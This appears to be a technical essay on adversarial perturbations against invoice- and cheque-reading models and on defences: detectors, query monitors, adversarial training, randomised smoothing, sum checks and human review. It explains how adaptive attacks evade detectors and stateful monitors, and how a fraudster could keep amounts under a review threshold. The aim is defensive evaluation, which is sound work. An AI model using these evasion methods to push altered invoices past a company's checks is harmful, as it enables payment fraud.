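Another type of detector runs the model twice, once on the page as received and once after blurring, compression or added noise. If a slight blur changes the extracted total from 7,250.00 to 1,250.00, the detector flags the page. This method assumes that the perturbation is more fragile than the content, which is doubtful for text because small print is also fine detail. JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of Fronteau and colleagues' classifiers on clean pages by 3 to 4 points, so a detector that compared the predicted categories before and after compression would have flagged at least about 3% of those pages.

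A company can also train a second model to distinguish ordinary pages from attacked ones. It works only if future attacks resemble those in its training data.

Query monitors look for runs of nearly identical submissions rather than analyzing the content of any single page. They rely on the assumption that an attacker has to try many versions of a page before one works.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

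An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of how a finished defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack on it. A detector tested only on older attacks may have learned to recognise only those.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They first used their C&W attack without regard to the detector, then changed the attack's objective to include evading the detector.

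An attacker can target a classifier and a separate detection network together by treating "adversarial" as one more category. Its logit is the highest ordinary logit multiplied by *D* + 1, where *D* is the detector's score and is positive for images it flags. If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and *D* is 0.2, the extra category gets 12 and wins. If *D* is −0.2, it gets 8 and loses. An attack that makes the chosen ordinary category win therefore also evades the detector.

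The table shows how many attacks four of the detectors caught when the attacker ignored them, and how large a change (in L2) the attacker needed with and without the detector.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker ignored it | Change needed without it | Change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" category | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate second network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
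| Second network reading internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random disabling of units (dropout) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

An attacker could evade the first two detectors by making the change about a tenth larger, despite their excellent results in the third column. Kernel density estimation did better on MNIST, where it raised the necessary change to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of the attacked photographs looked more typical of their new category than the originals did.

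Blurring removed 80% of the C&W attacks that had barely succeeded. But a blur is a fixed calculation on the pixels, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network and compute gradients through it. Carlini and Wagner did this and evaded the blur without needing a larger change to the image.

The dropout detector runs a network many times with random units switched off and flags an image if the answers vary. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" first tested it with an adaptive attack whose combined objective was hard to optimise, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A second attack, which had to fool many fixed random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time. With only the first test, the detector would have seemed fairly robust. The paper still rated it the best of the ten detectors it examined, because it made the necessary change to CIFAR-10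 images about five times as large, though people still couldn't see the change.

An attacker doesn't always need the detector's weights. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the extra-category defence on separate halves of the MNIST training data and attacked one copy. The resulting perturbations fooled the other copy 98% of the time. Their average size was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for transfer between two undefended networks. A supplier who knows what sort of detector a company uses could in principle include a similar one in his surrogate.

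Combining detectors doesn't necessarily help. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes successful attacks on feature squeezing, which compares a model's outputs before and after simplifying the image, and on a group of detectors. The attacks needed only small changes to the image, and the group was not much harder to fool than its individual members.

### One detector followed through

By 2020, most papers that proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and weakened every one. Its attacks used existing techniques with objectives better matched to each defence.

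One of the thirteen, called "The Odds are Odd", adds random noise to an image and watches the logits. Write *m* for the lead of the predicted category over some other category. The detector calculates how much of that lead disappears, on average, when it adds noise *η*:

$$m(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\,[\,m(x + \eta)\,]$$

If the lead shrinks by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and an attacker wants the software to file an office-supplies invoice under travel:

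| Page | Lead of "travel" | Average lead after noise | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real travel invoice | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | Accepted |
| PGD attack | 30.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | Rejected |
| C&W attack | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 | Rejected |
| Adaptive attack | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | Accepted |

PGD maximizes the wrong class's lead, so the model becomes far more confident than it is about real pages. C&W stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the model's prediction. The detector catches both because of these traits, which come from the two methods rather than from adversarial perturbations in general.

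Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image from another category and perturbed the attacked image until its logits matched. The original paper claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels. The detector caught 17% of the new attacks, and a slower version of it that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the gradient over the detector's noise, it caught none, a lower rate than its false alarms on unaltered images. The attack fooled the classifier every time.

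Another detector, which relied on adversarial training, held up better, so detectors described as "broken" can differ in how badly they fail. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37% in one design and from 30% to 11% in another. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a stronger attack would lower these figures much further.

### Detectors since 2025

Some newer papers apply these lessons. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its detector with attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible evaluation must attack the detector directly. *VALD* (2026), which proposes a detector for vision-language models, instead describes an evaluation on photographs with three existing attacks, including M-Attack, all unmodified. This is a sensible first test, but a detector can pass it and still miss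 attacks designed to evade it, as the one in "The Odds are Odd" did.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found large differences between defences against visible patches. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, remained robust. The paper attributes such resilience partly to complex or random components that make gradients hard to use.

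That explanation should make a buyer cautious, because earlier defences with the same property were broken. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 deliberately made a network's output so jagged that its gradients were useless, and the reported accuracy of its adversarially trained version was 50% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence mixed each image with random others, and its reported accuracy was about 57% under an adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the mixing, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same model without the defence. PAD may be more robust, but a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of that.

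*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of defences that later attacks broke. It concludes that no defence yet combines guarantees, scale and practical robustness for deployed systems that read images and text.

### Why strong detection claims are suspect

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt high detection rates. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust to changes of size *ε* can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size *ε*/2.

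Suppose a system reads invoice totals and can reject a page. It counts as robust on a particular invoice if it accepts the clean page and reads the correct total, and if it either rejects or correctly reads every version with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. Now an attacker sends a version with changes of up to 4 levels. The new classifier, which can't reject anything, works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the received page. If it accepts the page, return its reading.
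2. If it rejects the page, search all images within 4 levels of the received page for one that it accepts, and return the reading of that image.

The search always finds an image that the system accepts, because the clean page is accepted and is within 4 levels of the received page. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within 4 levels of the received page, so it is at most 8 levels from the clean page. The system correctly reads the total on any image it accepts in that range, so the new classifier returns the correct total for every change of up to 4 levels.

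Error-correcting codes follow the same principle. A code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

This classifier would be too slow to run on a real page. Each of the 786,432 pixels can have up to nine possible values, so the number of images to search has about 750,000 digits. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers today, so it would be surprising if even an impractically slow classifier far outperformed the best known ones.

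He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2.9 in L2. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier had 30%. Either the detector amounted to an unreported breakthrough in classification, or its claimed accuracy was wrong. Such figures usually arose because the detectors had not been tested against a strong adaptive attack.

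The test can give reason to doubt a detector, but passing it doesn't show that the detector works. "The Odds are Odd" was one of the two whose claims looked plausible, since its implied accuracy of 66% was below the best classifier's 79%. But the adaptive attack reduced its detection rate to zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem would rule out detection only if robust classification were impossible, and people's ability to read through small changes suggests that it isn't. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector robust at *ε*, again by an impractical search. A detector may therefore be able to handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. The best provable results on CIFAR-10 fit this closely. A classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, and a detector has 37% for changes of up to 8.

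The theorem also doesn't apply to every attack on a document. Its proof adds two distances, and the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't add in the way the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover detectors for adversarial stamps. Because the theorem concerns the worst possible change, a detector may still catch a criminal who downloads a standard attack and doesn't adapt it.

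In some data, though, detecting attacked inputs is no easier than classifying them correctly, even for changes of the same size. In the model with 10,000 faint features, a detector that rejected the attacked inputs would also reject the ordinary inputs that look just like them. A classifier with a detector that rejects or mislabels at most 1% of ordinary inputs can reject or correctly label at most 9% of attacked ones, the same limit as without a detector.

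### Ten attacks in a million pages

Even a detector that works may be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a company processes one million pages, of which ten contain a perturbation. The detector catches 95% of attacked pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 9.5 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, and the chance that a flagged page is really an attack is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 999{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.00095$$

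or about 1 in 1,050. If a clerk spends two minutes on each flagged page, the company pays for more than 330 hours of work to find nine or ten attacks. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last 5% of attacks:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 in 2 |

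Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report at least the share of attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, the networks they tested that had been trained to recognise attacks caught 70% of them only at a false-alarm rate of 40%. In the example, that would mean 400,000 false alarms for seven detected attacks.

Nobody knows how many attacked pages a real company receives, and ten in a million may be too high. A flagged page is still about 95 times as likely as an average page to be an attack, so the alarm could help decide which large payments to check again. But if attackers adapt and the detector catches none of them, it still raises the 10,000 false alarms.

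### Monitoring for repeated queries

A query monitor stores a compact description of every query and compares each new one with the earlier ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service can reject the query or ban the account. This method is suited to detecting attacks like the one on cheque-reading software, in which many queries differed by only a pixel or two.

An early monitor emptied its store whenever it caught a query. According to *Blacklight* (2020), this made it miss most of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker could continue with several accounts. The Blacklight monitor instead keeps one store for all accounts and empties it about once a day. Blacklight's developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet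 Secure* (2023). *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading query attacks to as little as 0%.

Attackers also adapted to the monitors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that newer attacks adjust the direction and size of their steps to keep successive queries just below the similarity threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a stricter monitor and tests it against one of these attacks, OARS. OARS still succeeded, but only by adding a lot of visible noise. The paper argues that any other way around the monitor would need as much noise, but this is a prediction about untried attacks.

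Invoices would probably cause more false alarms than photographs. A supplier's March and April invoices may share a template and differ only in the date, number and amount, so an honest supplier can look a little like an attacker making small changes to one page. *Query Provenance Analysis* lists unexpectedly similar innocent queries as a weakness of comparing submissions one by one, though it doesn't mention invoices.

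Monitoring for repeated, similar submissions doesn't help against a transfer attack that submits one document, however strict the monitor is. The attacker does all the trial and error on his own computer, so the company receives a single page with nothing similar before it except perhaps his earlier invoices.

A monitor might still detect two variations of the attack. If the attacker trains the surrogate by querying the company's model, as in the method of Papernot and colleagues, many of those queries are near-copies of each other. If he sends the same perturbed page to 20 companies that use one vendor's online service, a store of pages from all the vendor's customers could reveal the copies. He can avoid detection in the first case by starting from a public model, and in the second by sending each company a different invoice.

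### White paper, scan noise and stamps

Blank paper might seem to make attacks easier to detect, because one of the ten detectors from 2017 picked up changes to the blank borders of images. It used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images. Attacked MNIST digits contained much more of the patterns that rarely occur in real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders, where real digits almost always have pixels of exactly zero and the attacks had added faint values. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

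Perturbations are also detectable in an invoice that comes straight from accounting software. Its background pixels are all exactly 255, so scattered 253s and 254s are suspicious even though no person could see them. A program could find them by counting the background pixels below 255.

But an attacker can leave the background unchanged. Carlini and Wagner suggest doing this with the borders of MNIST images, and they found that attacks restricted to the common patterns evaded the detector. Suppose that on a page of 1,024 by 768 pixels, 5% of the pixels belong to logos, shading and the grey edges of letters, which can be made either lighter or darker. In the linear unit with typical weights, changing only those pixels by 8 levels shifts the score by 1.39, compared with 27.8 for changing every pixel, but that is still enough to reverse a gap of 1.0.

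Perturbations are harder to detect in scans because paper has texture, scanners add noise, and JPEG compression leaves faint ripples around letters. If the background already varies by about 3 levels (one standard deviation), an independent random-looking change of 2 levels raises the variation only to 3.6. A detector calibrated to the scanner could measure that difference on a large page, but a company receives scans from many machines, and an unaltered scan from a slightly noisier machine would look the same. To avoid flagging honest suppliers, the company would have to set the threshold high enough to let such changes through.

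Stamps cause a similar problem for detectors that look for adversarial patches. A bright square of strange colours would stand out in a photograph of a street, but many genuine invoices carry stamps, logos and handwritten notes. A detector trained on other kinds of image may flag all of these marks, and training it to ignore them may cause it to miss an attacker's patch too.

### Detectors for tampered documents

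Companies can already use detectors for ordinary forgery, which look for traces that editing leaves behind. For example, if a forger copies a digit from another part of a JPEG image, the digit's grid of compression blocks may no longer line up with the grid around it. *TextSleuth* (2024) describes a detector, DTD, that looks for such mismatches. For identity documents, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) lists moiré patterns, compression marks, paper texture and distorted colours among the traces that reveal a photographed screen or a reprint.

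An adversarial perturbation may leave none of these traces of editing. The attacker has not replaced the printed total of 1,250.00, so there is no edited digit to find. If the attacker changes the whole page and saves it once, the file also has only one compression grid. A perturbation confined to a patch, such as a logo, would leave a clearer boundary, but the detector would have to link the suspicious patch to the total.

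These detectors also struggle with the forgeries they are meant to catch. *ADCD-Net* (2025) reports that edits blend easily into a uniform background, and that existing document detectors aren't robust enough to degraded images. Dhouib and Vanier (2026), in *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline*, attribute the problem to the training data, because forgeries made by simple rules have obvious flaws that real ones rarely share. According to *Revisiting Tampered Scene Text Detection in the Era of Generative AI* (2024), DocTamper, a large standard collection, contains no forgeries made by hand or with AI models. *TextShield-R1* (2026) reports that earlier methods don't generalize across documents, street signs and identity cards.

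An issuer can avoid some of these problems by adding an invisible watermark before anyone else can alter the page. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tested this on 100 pairs of genuine and forged pages, in which the forged field typically covered 0.8% of the page. Random noise did little harm, leaving the score for locating the forgery at 0.87, but JPEG compression reduced the score to 0.32 at quality 90 and 0.14 at quality 70. The watermark can reveal only changes made after it was added, so it can't help when the attacker issues the invoice and perturbs it before watermarking it.

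Papers on tampered documents that report robustness usually mean robustness to accidental damage. *ADCD-Net*, for instance, reports results for five types of distortion. *TextSleuth* mentions one detector, DTL, that uses a form of adversarial training on its internal representations, but this does not show that it withstands an attacker who alters the page.

Tests of detectors on adversarially perturbed invoices or forms are hard to find and may not exist. Pintore and colleagues ran no detector on their attacked invoices and list detecting anomalous inputs as future work. Purnekar and colleagues attacked a forensic classifier for documents, but it was designed to identify printers, not perturbations.

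*PP3D* (2025) comes close in another field, with a detector for manipulative web pages that examines both a screenshot and the text OCR extracts from it. The paper tests the detector with PGD changes to the screenshots and five levels of damage to the text. It edits the text directly instead of letting the altered screenshots cause the OCR errors, so the two inputs may not have matched what a real attack would produce. The attacks were meant to hide manipulative pages from the detector, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it can recognise a perturbed invoice.

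## Safeguards that do not depend on spotting the perturbation

A perturbation does no damage if the model still reads the page correctly, or if the company catches the wrong value before it pays. Neither safeguard requires anyone to notice that the sender altered the page. Researchers have measured how well specially trained models resist attacks, though mostly on small photographs. The cheque test is the main measurement of the checks an accounts department can run on extracted values, and the rest of the case for them is reasoning about what an attacker would have to change.

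### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over the model's weights *θ* of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The maximization solves the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most for the current weights, and the minimization is ordinary training on the result. In practice, the developer runs PGD on a batch of images, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their true labels, and attacks the next batch using the new weights.

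If the maximum loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed perturbation would fool the model. But PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached a similar loss nearly every time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient attacks won't do much better. Their network classified 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under white-box attack and more than 64% under transferred attacks, which an outside supplier is more likely to use.

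Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. Training the paper's best model took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations, even though the task was only to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten categories.

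That model topped the public leaderboard RobustBench on 2 April 2026. It classified 93.68% of unchanged CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 73.71% under attacks of up to 8 levels per pixel. An undefended network scored 94.78% and 0% respectively. The 73.71% is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. For example, the second model on the list scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, but 73.10% under one adapted to its design.

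Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. With 100 categories instead of ten, the best result on RobustBench was 42.66%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, it was 62.12% for changes of up to 4 levels (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

Bunzel also found that the robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images than ordinary models of the same design. An invoice classifier that lost that much accuracy would misfile 850 more pages in every 10,000, which is a lot of extra errors to accept if attacks are rare. Fronteau and colleagues saw a much smaller loss when classifying documents by category, but nobody in these studies trained a model to read out amounts.

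Progress has also slowed, and the newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% regardless of computing power. In their small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked photographs correctly, because roughly a tenth no longer looked like the original object. Printed text has much more contrast, so it should stay recognizable more often.

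### Attacks the training didn't include

Developers must choose a budget before training, but attackers can exceed it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) compares models trained for different budgets from 0 to 8 levels. At each test budget, the most accurate model was nearly always the one trained for it. Training for strong attacks reduced accuracy under weak ones, while models trained for weak attacks remained vulnerable to strong ones. A model trained to withstand changes of 8 levels across the page may therefore fail against a stamp whose pixels change by 96 levels.

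The protection from adversarial training also depends on the type of attack. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models resisted only the types of attack they had trained on. This weakness helps the paper's case for a rival defence, which cleans the image before classification. But the paper also reports that adversarial training coped better than earlier cleaning methods with different attacks of the *same* type.

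In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, presented at the document engineering conference DocEng, Amerehi and Healy (2025) computed a perturbation with the one-step gradient method and transformed it slightly before adding it to the image. Classifiers that had withstood both the ordinary one-step attack and the much stronger AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, were vulnerable to the transformed perturbation.

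How worrying this is depends on whether the transformed perturbation stays within the budget. Moving a pattern sideways by a pixel doesn't make any of its values larger. If such a pattern succeeds within the budget, AutoAttack missed a weakness it should have found, and the leaderboard scores are too high. If the transformation exceeds the budget, this is another case of a defence failing outside its training conditions. Amerehi and Healy warn of both problems. Their paper covers image classifiers in general, so it doesn't show how often an invoice reader would fail.

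### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee against every perturbation below a certain size, including ones nobody has invented. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much an attacker can alter the image without changing that answer.

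Suppose there are two possible answers, the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gives the winning one. An attacker who changes the page by *δ* moves the centre of the noise. The classifier most easily fooled by this has a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original page. After the change, the winning answer's share is still at least

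$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With more than two answers, if the runner-up has a share *q*, the guaranteed radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\Big)$$

For example, suppose *σ* is 0.25 of the brightness range, or 64 levels, and the model classifies 99% of the copies as "office supplies" and 1% as "travel". Then *R* is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58, or about 148 levels in L2. On a page of 1,024 by 768 pixels, the guarantee covers a change of 8 levels to any 343 pixels. Changing every pixel by 8 levels gives an L2 size of 7,094, which is 48 times too large. Covering that change with the same vote would require noise with a standard deviation of 12 times the full brightness range, which would make the page illegible.

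The measured results on ImageNet show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the radius grows:

| Guaranteed L2 radius (brightness from 0 to 1) | Correct with this guarantee | Correct on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The software can't calculate *p* exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Voting with only 100 copies and no stated radius took 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force close votes, which would give clerks more invoices to read but would not cause a false payment.

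This method works poorly for long text because one answer has to win the vote clearly. Suppose a model reads each character of a noisy page correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It gets a 4,000-character page entirely right in only 1.8% of the copies, so no transcription comes close to a majority and the method can't guarantee any radius. Voting on each character separately doesn't easily solve this, because one missing character shifts all the later ones. The method is also slow, since 100,000 transcriptions at one second each take 28 hours.

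Smoothing is more promising for a single amount. The same model would read all eight characters of 1,250.00 correctly in 99.2% of the copies, enough for a radius of 2.4*σ*. These figures are calculated rather than measured on invoices, and small print may become unreadable at fairly low noise. The guarantee is also only that the answer won't change, so if the model misreads the clean page, smoothing preserves the error.

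### Whether the amounts add up

Accounting software can also check whether the extracted values are consistent. Suppose an invoice lists one machine at 1,000.00 and five filters at 50.00 each:

| | Printed page | Only the total misread | Three fields misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 × 1,000.00 = 1,000.00 | 1 × 1,000.00 = 1,000.00 | 7 × 1,000.00 = 7,000.00 |
| Filters | 5 × 50.00 = 250.00 | 5 × 50.00 = 250.00 | 5 × 50.00 = 250.00 |
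| Sum of the lines | 1,250.00 | 1,250.00 | 7,250.00 |
| Extracted total | 1,250.00 | 7,250.00 | 7,250.00 |
| Sum check | Passes | Fails | Passes |

To pass, the attacker has to make the software read a 1 as a 7 in the quantity, the line amount and the total. If the invoice includes sales tax, the tax has to change as well. Pintore and colleagues attacked several answers at once, and their results suggest that changing several fields is much harder than changing one, at least on Donut, although none of their targets were amounts.

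The sum check doesn't cover values outside the arithmetic, such as the bank account, currency or supplier's name. Unlike a perturbation detector, it also catches ordinary misreadings. Most of its alarms point to a number that somebody needs to correct, even when there is no attack.

### Records the sender can't edit

Matching the invoice with the purchase order would catch the misreading in the third column of the table, because the company ordered one machine and the software read seven. Even an attacker who makes the figures on the invoice agree with each other can't change the order. Matching doesn't help with bills that have no order, such as many utility bills and legal fees, or with increases small enough for the company to tolerate. It can also fail if the software finds the order by reading its number from the page, because a misread number could lead it to a larger open order from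 the same supplier.

If the company always pays the bank account it has on file, an outsider can't divert a payment by making the software misread the account number on a genuine supplier's invoice. This doesn't stop a dishonest supplier from inflating the total, because that supplier wants the money to go to the account on file. The protection also disappears if the software updates the stored details from incoming invoices without a separate confirmation.

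These conclusions follow from what each check compares. Pintore et al. and Nguyen Tien and Le evaluated attacks only up to the model's output, so their results don't show how many would get past such records.

### Two readers that have to agree

Requiring a cheque's numerals and words to agree is the safeguard that has been tested. It probably made the attack harder, but Balkanski and colleagues still succeeded on about one cheque in six.

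A second model reading the same document stops perturbations that depend on quirks of the first. If each model independently returned the attacker's amount 10% of the time, both would do so 1% of the time. In practice their errors are not independent, because models trained for the same task learn similar patterns. An attacker who has both models can also optimise one perturbation against both.

Two products built on the same image encoder are a particularly bad pair. If a perturbation makes the encoder represent a 1 like a 7, both readers get the same false input, however different their later stages are. If 8 of the 10 percentage points come from such failures and affect both readers, the readers agree on the false amount at least 8% of the time instead of 1%. Han and colleagues used a watermark to attack an encoder's output, but they didn't test two readers that share an encoder.

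A buyer should therefore ask which encoder each product uses, as well as who sells it. For a digital PDF, the text layer could serve as the second reading, since changing the pixels doesn't alter it. But the sender also controls that layer and could hide the same false amount there.

### A person above a threshold

A clerk who reads 1,250.00 on the page and sees 7,250.00 on the screen can stop the payment whatever method the attacker used. But a busy clerk may approve the number already filled in without comparing it to the page. The volunteers in Han and colleagues' study found attacked pages readable, but they did not have to find a wrong amount in a queue of invoices.

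A review threshold limits the loss from each invoice but doesn't prevent the fraud. If clerks check everything above 5,000, the attacker can aim for 4,250.00 instead of 7,250.00 and still gain 3,000 per invoice, or 60,000 from twenty. The company can also check a random 5% of the invoices below the threshold, which gives a 64% chance that a clerk sees at least one of the twenty.
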